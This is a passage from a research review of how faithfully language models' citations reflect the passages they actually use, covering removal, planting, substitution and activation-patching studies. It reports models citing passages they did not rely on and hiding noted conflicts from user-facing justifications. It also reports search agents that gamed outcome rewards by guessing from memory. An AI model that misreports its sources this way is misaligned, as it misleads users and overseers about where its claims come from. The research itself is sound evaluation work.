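If removing one passage leaves the answer unchanged, that does not prove the model didn't use the passage. Removing passage 1 alone causes a drop of 0.01 and removing passage 2 alone causes a drop of 0.02, but removing both causes a drop of 0.75.

Comparing comprehensiveness with sufficiency can help reveal the problem. Passage 1 has a comprehensiveness of only 0.01, which suggests that it is unimportant, but its sufficiency is 0.02, so it supports the answer almost as well alone as both passages do together.

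Shapley values, a concept from game theory, divide the joint effect between the passages. With two passages, each one's value is the average of what it adds to an empty prompt and what it adds when the other passage is already there:

- Passage 1: ½ × [(0.93 − 0.20) + (0.95 − 0.94)] = 0.37
- Passage 2: ½ × [(0.94 − 0.20) + (0.95 − 0.93)] = 0.38

The values add up to the joint effect of 0.75. Computing them exactly requires a prompt for every combination of passages, or 1,024 prompts for 10 passages and over a million for 20. Attribution methods such as ContextCite test only a sample of combinations.

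Shapley values still don't show which passage the model used for a particular answer. Suppose a model used passage 1 and would have used passage 2 only if passage 1 were missing. It could produce the same four probabilities as a model that always combined the two, and both passages would again receive nearly equal values.

What the model learned in training can make both passages redundant, as in the Kampala case, and editing the prompt can't remove it. If the model in the example had learned the answer in training, the answer's probability with neither passage might be 0.94 instead of 0.20. Removing both passages would then lower that probability by 0.01, and their Shapley values would be 0.00 and 0.01.

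Jain and Vedam found redundancy in the evidence for real questions. They took 51 questions for which the search had retrieved at least two supporting passages, then removed each passage separately and both together. They scored answers with F1, which here measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. The average score fell by 0.205 and 0.186 when they removed one passage at a time, and by 0.493 when they removed both.

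In 7 of the 51 questions, the model still answered correctly when either passage was removed, but failed when both were removed. For example, it could still identify a book series after losing either of two relevant articles. These questions come from a dataset designed to require information from more than one passage. Ordinary search results probably contain more redundancy, because several pages often state the same fact.

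In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer. As a control, they deleted another sentence with the same number of tokens from a separate copy of the text. In 63% to 78% of these pairs of deletions, neither one changed the answer. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Lei and Liu did not examine whether the models quoted the sentences.

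The deletions still affected the models. Before writing the first token of its answer, a model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. Lei and Liu compared the pattern of these scores before and after each deletion. Where the answer had not changed, deleting the supporting sentence changed the pattern more than deleting the other sentence did in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

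The drop in the probability of the original answer, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures, was larger for the supporting sentence in only 53.9% of pairs. So measuring the model's confidence in its original answer, instead of checking whether the answer changed, may not solve the problem. A shift in the scores of other tokens doesn't mean that the model needed the sentence for its answer, but it does show that the sentence can have an effect without changing the answer.

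Researchers can reduce the problem by removing together all the passages that state the same fact, or all the spans the model quoted. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that future work remove several steps together. If the answer then changes, at least one of the removed pieces mattered. If it stays the same, the model may have relied on memory, the wording of the question, or evidence the researchers overlooked.

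### Does the altered input mislead the test?

Removing a passage can also make it seem more important than it was. Text with a gap or placeholder may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the answer may change because the input is strange, regardless of what was removed.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this objection. Suppose researchers train a classifier to label single words as positive or negative, then test it by replacing the word with a mask. The classifier was never trained on masks, so its response depends largely on things like the random numbers used to initialize it. Those random numbers then affect the word's importance score.

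Hase and colleagues accept that replacing the word changed this classifier's prediction. Their objection is mainly about how to interpret that change, because people expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

One study compared five ways of removing words from the input of two small language models, using accuracy as a sign of how unusual the altered text was to the model. Accuracy was highest when the words were masked or when the model was prevented from attending to them. Compared with the best method, deleting the words reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 points, and filling the gaps with text from another model often reduced it by more than 10 points.

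Their proposed solution is to include inputs with missing words in training. This improved accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and reduced accuracy on normal inputs by 0.7 points on average. With one way of selecting important words, comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the original scores may therefore have reflected the strangeness of the altered text. But the extra training also teaches a model to answer from fragments, which could make it less dependent on any particular words. Outside researchers can't apply this solution to a commercial model they can't retrain.

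Afolabi and colleagues answer this objection to their medical study by saying that redaction has little effect on classification, citing *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). The evidence for this is limited. Madsen and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when they varied or omitted the instruction telling the model how redactions would be marked. This shows that mentioning redactions did little harm, but not that redacting the text did little harm.

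Madsen and colleagues also warned the model in their prompts that words might be missing, and allowed it to answer "unknown". But the medical prompt required one of five diagnoses or treatments, so a model without the evidence it needed still had to guess. The guess could match the original answer, which would make the removed evidence seem unnecessary.

The objection mainly casts doubt on findings that a passage mattered, because strange text is more likely to change an answer than to preserve it. In the medical study, about nine in ten removals left the answer unchanged, which an unfamiliar placeholder is unlikely to explain.

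Replacing a passage with ordinary text avoids the need for a placeholder. Jain and Vedam replaced the passage with a real one that covered a related topic but did not support the answer. Qwen's accuracy was 27.0% with the replacement and 28.5% when they only removed the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 49% with the replacement and 48% without it. The gap left by removing the passage was therefore probably not the main cause of the errors, although a replacement can also cause errors by introducing misleading information.

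*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a different kind of fluent edit, in which a model rewrites part of the input to try to change its own prediction. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. These edits keep the text readable, but they may add evidence for the new answer as well as remove evidence for the old one. If so, a changed prediction shows that the edit mattered, but not that the model had relied on the words it replaced.

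## What makes a model cite one passage and not another

A citation is part of a model's output, and its causes may differ from those of the answer. Researchers can look for the citation's causes by editing the prompt and checking whether the citation changes while the answer stays the same. Those who have done this studied citation markers, not verbatim quotations.

### The planting test

The planting test copies words from the model's answer into another passage and checks whether the model then cites that passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, ran it on Command-R+. This model has 104 billion parameters, and the company Cohere trained it to answer from documents and cite them. The researchers used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real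 user questions, and gave the model five short Wikipedia passages for each. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and attaches citations to short phrases. When the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers append the cited phrase to a passage that the model did not cite for it. Here they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and put this in the prompt as passage 5.
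3. The model answers again with the altered prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the phrase now has a citation to the altered passage. Command-R+ cited passages 1, 2 and 5.

Apart from the planted name, the Nixon passage has nothing to do with *Rocky*, so the new citation probably came from matching the name. The researchers planted phrases in three kinds of passage:

| Where they planted the phrase | Answers that still contained the phrase | Of these, answers that cited the planted passage |
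|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 of 1,344 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 of 702 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for a different phrase | 525 of 829 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues discarded the answers that no longer contained the phrase, because these had no matching citation to compare. They found that the model cited up to 57% of the planted passages, and they conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This is too strong, because the figure doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are false. Command-R+ cited about three passages per phrase on average, so it could cite the planted passage alongside the original ones, as in the *Rocky* example. The original citations may still have been accurate.

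The way Command-R+ generates citations may also encourage word matching. It first writes an answer without citations, then writes it again with them. Because the answer is already complete when the model chooses a citation, it could easily choose by looking for the same words in the passages. A model that cites as it composes its answer might behave differently.

The researchers also checked whether the planted passages contained enough information to answer the question. They took the cases where the model had cited a planted passage and reran the question with only that passage in the prompt. The model reproduced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had only passages it had originally cited. This suggests that most planted passages were insufficient, but the evidence is weak because the model reproduced the phrase less than half the time even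 with the passages it had originally cited.

The experiment does not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted words. This matters because citations vary by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh (2026) repeated identical prompts with GPT-5.4 in *CITECHOICE*, its decision whether to cite a particular source changed 15% of the time.

### The planting test with a control

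Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with this comparison added. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and told it to answer only from five numbered passages and end every sentence with exactly one citation. Under this rule, a sentence can cite the planted passage only in place of the original one.

Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most characters from the model's sentence and added them to another passage. One question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still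 in the prompt.

A program scored each case by finding the sentence in the new answer with the highest Jaccard similarity to the original and checking whether that sentence cited the planted passage. The table shows how much the planted words raised the rate of such citations.

| Dataset | Planted in a retrieved passage the model had not cited | Planted in a passage from an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
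| Natural Questions (NQ) | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8 points |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4 points |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6 points |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1 points |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether either difference explains its lower rate.

Their no-planting control uses the same prompt without the planted words. The effect of planting is the citation rate with the words minus the rate without them. In the first column, the control rate is zero by design. Deleting the words restores the original prompt, and the model would then repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage, because the researchers had it always choose the most probable next token. The second column needed new runs because an unrelated passage might attract a citation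 even without the planted words. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%) across the study's four models.

The control made a much larger difference when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Under a looser score, which counted a citation to that passage anywhere in the answer, planting lowered the citation rate from 100% to between 79% and 90%. The control rate was 100% because the researchers had selected passages that the original answers cited. Without the control, the rates after planting would have looked like strong evidence that planting works.

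When only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words were counted, planting raised the citation rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points. Only the RAGTruth figure, 10.6 points, comes from a large number of questions. Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 55% for a similar kind of passage, and the misleading 79% to 90% does not undermine that result because they counted only citations for the planted phrase.

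A better control would also plant four unrelated words, since any small edit might disturb the citations. After the edit, 10% to 21% of the passages that the model had already cited lost their citations. However, inserting a whole unrelated passage almost never attracted a citation, while adding four words from the claim attracted one in about 2% to 11% of cases. A random disturbance would rarely move a citation to a passage on a different subject, so the shared words are the likely cause of the new citations.

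### How to interpret a moved citation

Khan and Bhuyan call roughly one citation in seven unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions and roughly one in eleven on QAMPARI. The planting test does not establish that these citations are unfaithful, because the planted passage contains part of the claim and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. "Heath Ledger plays the", at the end of a text about Batman and the Joker, is some evidence of who plays the Joker. The Ledger article is a much better source, but citing the other passage is not clearly wrong.

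Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection. They suggest checking a sample of moved citations by hand to see how often it applies, but have not done so. The Nixon passage is a clearer case of a bad citation because the rest of it is unrelated to the question.

A moved citation also doesn't prove that the original passage was unused. The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 both times and chosen the citation separately by comparing words. If so, only the second citation was false. The model may instead have known the answer from training, though *Cited but Unused* traced only 1.2% to 15.7% of claims to memory, depending on the model. Planting words in passage 4 can't distinguish these explanations, though removing passage 1 could help.

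A citation that does not move doesn't prove that the model used the passage either. The original passage may share more than four words with the claim, so a model that cites entirely by matching words could still cite it. The 14% on Natural Questions measures how often four shared words were enough to redirect a citation while a better source was available. It is therefore not an estimate of how many citations are false, or an upper limit on that number.

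Readers who rely on matching words may still take a match as a sign that the answer came from the passage, when the match may only have caused the model to cite it.

### Does training for correct answers improve citations?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which are models trained to search for information and read the results before answering. The agents' developers trained all three from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer. Such training might teach a model to rely more on what it reads, and so to cite more accurately.

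The table shows how often each model's citation moved to a retrieved passage that it had not originally cited.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was measurably better than the base model. Only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search did worse than the base model on RAGTruth.

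The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. This is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so the experiment could have missed a substantial improvement. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. The RAGTruth intervals are narrower and exclude an improvement of even one point for any agent.

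The agents, which normally run their own searches, also had to work in an unfamiliar format, answering in one turn from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model. The results therefore don't show how the agents cite when they search for themselves. They also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents had additional training data.

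The lack of improvement is unsurprising because citing the wrong passage did not reduce the agents' reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a related problem in which agents rewarded only for outcomes learned to retrieve evidence and then guess from memory.

Some developers have changed the reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a reward for correct citations that form a chain leading to the answer, which encourages the model to cite passages that support its answer. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) rewards actions that depend on the retrieved evidence, which is closer to rewarding the model for using that evidence. It reports better performance on seven benchmarks and less reasoning from prior knowledge.

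Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model when its citation follows planted words. This could teach the model to cite the passage it used. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model trained this way might only learn to ignore stray text there.

### Position, dates and layout

Other features of a passage also affect whether models cite it. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials in which they gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in one feature, and recorded which review each model cited first. They replaced brand names with invented ones so that the models could not favor familiar brands, and ran each pair in both orders to separate the effect of content from that of position.

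Each effect is reported as an odds ratio. A ratio of 6 means that the model cited one version first about six times for every time it cited the other first. Including the important words of the question gave ratios from 6 to 40, depending on the model. A date of 2026 instead of 2019 gave ratios from 14 to more than 10,000. Being listed first gave ratios above 1,700 in every model, so the models almost always cited the first review. The largest ratios are imprecise, but the direction of the effect is clear.

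The effect of the question's words is consistent with the planting test, but a review that contains those words may also be more useful. The date is harder to defend as a sign of usefulness, because the two versions differed in no other facts.

Selvam and Ghosh studied a more realistic setting, in which GPT-5.4 ran its own web searches to answer everyday questions. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the search results, but only 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. This gap could be due to the quality of the pages, since search engines are designed to put the best ones first.

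To test this, the researchers chose 113 pairs of pages that appeared to support the same fact, 103 of which a human reviewer later confirmed. They replayed each conversation with the two pages' positions swapped and had the model write a new answer. A page was 7.9 points more likely to be cited in the higher position, but the difference was 0.0 points in a further test with 56 pairs. Position therefore probably explains much less of the original gap than the raw figures suggest. Its effect may be larger when there are only two sources and researchers record only the first citation, as Vishwakarma and colleagues did.

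Selvam and Ghosh also wrote two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer on average, while the competing page lost almost none. The shared facts appeared in the answers about equally often in both conditions, as judged by a language model. A page can therefore gain citations without a similar change in the facts that appear in the answer.

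It is less clear whether the layout itself caused the gain, because the rewriting also changed some wording. Changing only the layout produced inconsistent results. Vishwakarma and colleagues found little effect from formatting. Neither study tested whether the model relied on the pages it cited.

### What happens inside the model

Editing the prompt can show that a feature affects citations, but not how the model makes the decision. To study this, van Dort and Heuss used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes numbers called activations for every token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with two landmarks:

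1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace some of the activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from "Rome" to "Paris".

If replacing one component's activations causes a large shift, that component carries information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the shift does not come from their language or grammar.

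Researchers can patch by copying activations from a run that shows a behavior into one that does not, to see what restores the behavior. They can also copy in the other direction, to see what breaks it. If a behavior requires two components, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one stops the behavior. If either component is enough, breaking only one has no effect. Redundant passages cause the same problem in a removal test.

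Van Dort and Heuss ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an unrelated document of the same grammatical form. For the Uganda question, the unrelated document might be "Lima is the capital of Peru." After the model wrote its answer, they measured its preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. Let D be the model's score for an opening bracket minus its score for a period. The effect of copying activations from the relevant run into the unrelated one is:

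Effect = (D after patching − D with the unrelated document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the unrelated document)

Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If patching raises D from −2 to 1, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5, so the patch restores half of the preference for citing.

The earliest important step involved "Uganda", the entity that appeared in both the question and the document. A first-layer component processed the word in the document, and the model carried this information forward to the same word in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this as an internal mark that the entity also appears in the document.

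Many components in the middle layers then contributed to the decision. Disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of the citation behavior, while restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This suggests that the model cites only when several conditions hold at once.

If the model cited a document because the answer came from there, its representation of the answer should have been among the strongest drivers of the citation, but it was not. This evidence has some gaps:

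- Matching the entity is a reasonable way to judge relevance, and the prompt told the model to cite relevant information.
- The experiment compared only relevant and unrelated documents. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would show whether the country's name is enough to trigger a citation.
- Patching detects only differences between two runs. If the model writes "Kampala" in both, the method could miss an effect of the word itself on the citation.

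The researchers also scaled the outputs of the components they had identified. Multiplying those that promoted citation by 1.2 induced more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers' correctness. Multiplying those of necessary components by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss in correctness. The second result is less convincing because it covers only 13 cases. The first shows that the citation can change while the answer stays the same, so the two have at least partly separate causes.

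These components seem to control how readily the model cites, not only whether it cites appropriately. When van Dort and Heuss amplified them across all the questions, the model cited relevant documents more often, but also cited irrelevant ones slightly more often.

A test with only one document can't show how the model chooses which document to cite, so the researchers tried the same components on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from several documents. Amplifying the components raised the share of cases in which the model cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. A stronger setting increased the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations from 4 to 124, still under 2% of the questions. These figures may be slightly too low, because the model sometimes wrote phrases such as "from Document 1" instead of using a citation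 marker.

Amplifying the components also raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 55% to 64%. The components therefore affected the answers as well as the citations, so answering and citing may be less separate when a model has to combine several documents.

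## Changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer follows

A substitution test changes a fact in the input and repeats the question. Suppose a researcher edits the passage about Uganda so that it names Gulu, another Ugandan city, as the capital. A model that takes its answer from the passage will now write "Gulu", while a model that relies on memory will still write "Kampala". Removing the passage could not distinguish these models if both had learned the capital in training, because both could still answer "Kampala".

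*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) introduced this kind of edit for question answering. Researchers often express the results as a memorization ratio, which *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines as follows:

Memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the number of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the number for which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions, the substitute to 70 and something else to 10, the ratio is 20/90, or 22%.

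A low ratio can mean that the model relies on the passage over its memory or that it never learned the original answer. To separate these explanations, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also tested recall without any conflicting text. On some topics, such as who wrote a given book, small models could recall almost nothing, so an edited passage had little stored knowledge to contradict.

### How often a cited claim comes from memory

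*Cited but Unused* applied the test to answers with citation markers. The researchers used 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers, and six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test has five steps:

1. The model answers from five retrieved passages and cites them by number.
2. A program looks for a number, typically a year, that occurs in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
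3. The program replaces that number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
4. The model answers again with the edited passages.
5. The program attributes the claim to the passages if the new answer contains the false value, and to memory if it contains the original. It discards answers that contain neither value, and most of those that contain both.

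When asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages. The edited passages gave the year as 1952, so the model's date came from memory. When asked when Apple made the first iPhone, the same model wrote that it came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. This citation is faithful even though the date is wrong, because the false year came from the passages.

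| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 58 of 491 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 206 of 388 (53%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 392 of 417 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 373 of 390 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 (89%) | 209 of 224 (93%) |
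| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 (94%) | 362 of 371 (98%) |

The last column omits answers that repeated the false value while objecting to it, which matters mainly for Qwen2.5-14B.

The share of classified claims that came from memory mostly rose with size among the Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B had about twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported similar rates in an older experiment, with a memorization ratio of 2% to 15% even after every document was altered.

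Larger models may answer from memory more often because they have memorized more facts. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value for 220 of 425 claims. In the substitution test, it answered from memory for 29 of those 220 claims (13.2%) and for 6 of the other 205 (2.9%).

For the remaining 191 of the 220 claims, the model switched to the false value. Removing all the passages would probably have left these answers unchanged, so a removal test would have counted the passages as unused. The substitution test attributes the same claims to the passages. The two results are compatible because one test compares the original prompt with a prompt that has no passages, and the other compares it with a prompt whose passages contain a different fact. But neither test shows whether the model copied the value or recalled it when the passages and its memory agreed.

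The 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore the share of claims for which the model relied on memory even though the passages contradicted it. The passages were unnecessary for about half of the claims (220 of 425).

### What the rate depends on

The first version of the experiment in *Cited but Unused* edited the text of each passage but not its title. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029, the model could still find 2016 in the title, and the program classifying the answers would wrongly attribute that answer to memory. Annotators checked 97 classified answers and disagreed with the program on 18, 15 of them for this reason. The researchers then edited the titles too and excluded values that also occurred in the question. The share of answers attributed to memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

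The corrected version still replaces only the value. If a passage mentions that the sequel to *Smokey and the Bandit* came out three years later, in 1980, a model can work out 1977 without remembering it. Such clues might explain some of the six claims for which Qwen2.5-7B repeated a value it could not state without the passages.

The rate also depends on how far the edit moves the value:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
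|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model has good reason to reject a date that is wrong by more than a century, so part of the rate measures resistance to implausible evidence. The smallest edits reduce this problem, so their lower rates are probably the better estimates. The rate also depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four.

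Because the program edits only numbers, the results may not apply to names. The models in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* kept the original answer more often when it was a number or date than when it was a person, place or organization. On two other datasets, only 16.5% and 21.8% of the answers contained a suitable number, which left too few memory claims for a reliable rate.

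Even on ASQA, the program discarded 19% to 24% of the answers with a suitable number. If the model relied on memory at a different rate in these answers than in the rest, the true rate would differ from the measured one. The model may also have left out the substituted value because it misread the passage or reasoned badly, rather than because it relied on memory.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, found many errors of this kind. They replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with fictitious ones, using rules to keep each text coherent, for example by preserving totals and the order of events. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, the accuracy of all nine models they tested fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions matched the original fact. The questions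 also used the fictitious names, which gave the models little to prompt recall of the original fact, so these percentages are not comparable with those from *Cited but Unused*.

### When the model notices the conflict

In 140 answers, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false value from the edited passage and the one from its memory, and added that the source seemed wrong. Asked when the last season of the TV series *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year 2029 but said this could be an error. *Cited but Unused* attributes such claims to the passages because the answer states the false value. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

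Three annotators judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the program's labels. Their majority verdict matched the program's label in 82.8% of the comparable cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program attributed the claim to the passages and the annotators attributed it to memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had repeated the passage while objecting to it. The annotators saw only the question, the passages and the answer, so their agreement supports the program's reading of the answers but is not independent evidence of what caused them.

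Other models often follow a false document without objecting. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five could reliably answer from memory. They added a document supporting a wrong answer and asked for a short justification followed by a choice. On most question sets, the models usually chose the document's answer, and only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict.

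Three of the models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, so someone reading the justification might never find out that the document contradicted what the model had learned. In a second experiment, with more realistic tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

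Whether a model follows the document also depends on the instructions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one sentence containing a false answer before each of 450 questions. The first two columns below cover all 450 questions, and the third covers a sample of 100.

| Model | False sentence before the question | After the model had given its own answer | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
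|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |

The figures show how often the model gave the false answer. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override. But missing knowledge doesn't explain the first column, because the models followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time even on the most widely known facts.

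The models in *ClashEval* (2024) followed false passages less often. When only the model's memory was correct, Claude Opus gave the passage's answer 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. The questions and edits were also different, so newer models may not be the only reason for the change.

Jeripity Venkata also suggests why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models follow documents. Replacing only a name leaves the rest of the passage matching the original name, which may make the edit look wrong. A passage written from scratch to support the false answer avoids this. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the two kinds of passage. Some of its false answers were also historically impossible, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, which a model might reject without remembering who his father was.

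### How much a citation reveals

The counts in *Cited but Unused* make it possible to calculate how much a citation should change a reader's estimate that a claim came from memory. This uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a sign appears in two groups:

Likelihood ratio = P(citation | memory) / P(citation | passages)

A ratio of 1 means that the sign is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help tell them apart. For Qwen2.5-7B, 35 of 35 memory claims and 373 of 390 passage claims carried a citation, giving a ratio of 1.00/0.956, or 1.05.

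Of the 425 claims, 35 (8.2%) came from memory. All 35 were among the 408 claims with a citation, or 8.6% of them. A claim with a citation was therefore very slightly more likely to have come from memory than claims overall, the opposite of what a reader would expect.

This small increase could easily be due to chance. With only 35 memory claims, the model's true citation rate for them could be as low as about 90%. The probability of memory would then fall to 7.8% when a citation is present. Either way, the citation barely changes the estimate. The same calculation gives similar results for the other models that cite regularly:

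| Model | Probability of memory | Probability given a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 15.4% |

The figures for Qwen2.5-14B exclude answers in which the model objected to the passages. Citations are so uninformative because these models attach them to nearly every claim. They would be more informative if the models left them off claims made from memory.

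These results concern citation markers. The same calculation for verbatim quotations needs its own data, because we can't infer how often models quote from how often they use citation markers. As a hypothetical example, if a model quoted a passage for 40% of the claims it drew from memory and 80% of the claims it drew from the passage, a quotation would lower the probability that a claim came from memory, from 8.2% to 4.3%.

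Researchers could not measure how well quotations indicate use by counting quotations in the answers to edited prompts. A model that recalls 1977 when every passage gives 1952 has no sentence with 1977 to copy. Quotations would therefore seem to be a much better sign of use than they are in ordinary prompts, where the passage and the memory usually agree. Researchers would need to count quotations in the answers to the original passages and use the edited passages only to classify the claims.

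### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but not Consulted*, tested whether the legal verdicts of seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, depend on the authority they name, such as a statute or precedent. The prompt required the models to name an authority, and they named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of responses, depending on the model and task. The experiment concerns named sources, not verbatim quotations.

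The researchers kept the facts of each case and replaced the authority. They used four benchmarks, with about 30 cases for each model and comparison:

| Benchmark | What the model decides | What the researchers replaced | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD | Which of five legal holdings fits a gap in a US court decision | The name of a cited precedent | 0.0% to 21.7% |
| ECHR | Whether a state violated an article of the European Convention on Human Rights | The article | 31.0% to 65.5% |
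| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court case belongs to an area of law | The area of law | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains an obligation | The obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on that authority. The models named the authority almost every time, whether or not replacing it changed the verdict, so the name has the same weakness as a citation marker. It is harder to say how often the verdict was independent of the authority.

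In CaseHOLD, Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the precedent's name, with "Doe v. Roe", and left the surrounding text intact. That text may describe the facts and the legal rule well enough to identify the right holding, so the figures may be low only because the name was redundant. They acknowledge this.

In the other three benchmarks, replacing the authority changes the question. For example, the model first decides whether a state violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. The correct answer to both may be no, in which case an unchanged verdict would not be evidence that the model disregarded the article.

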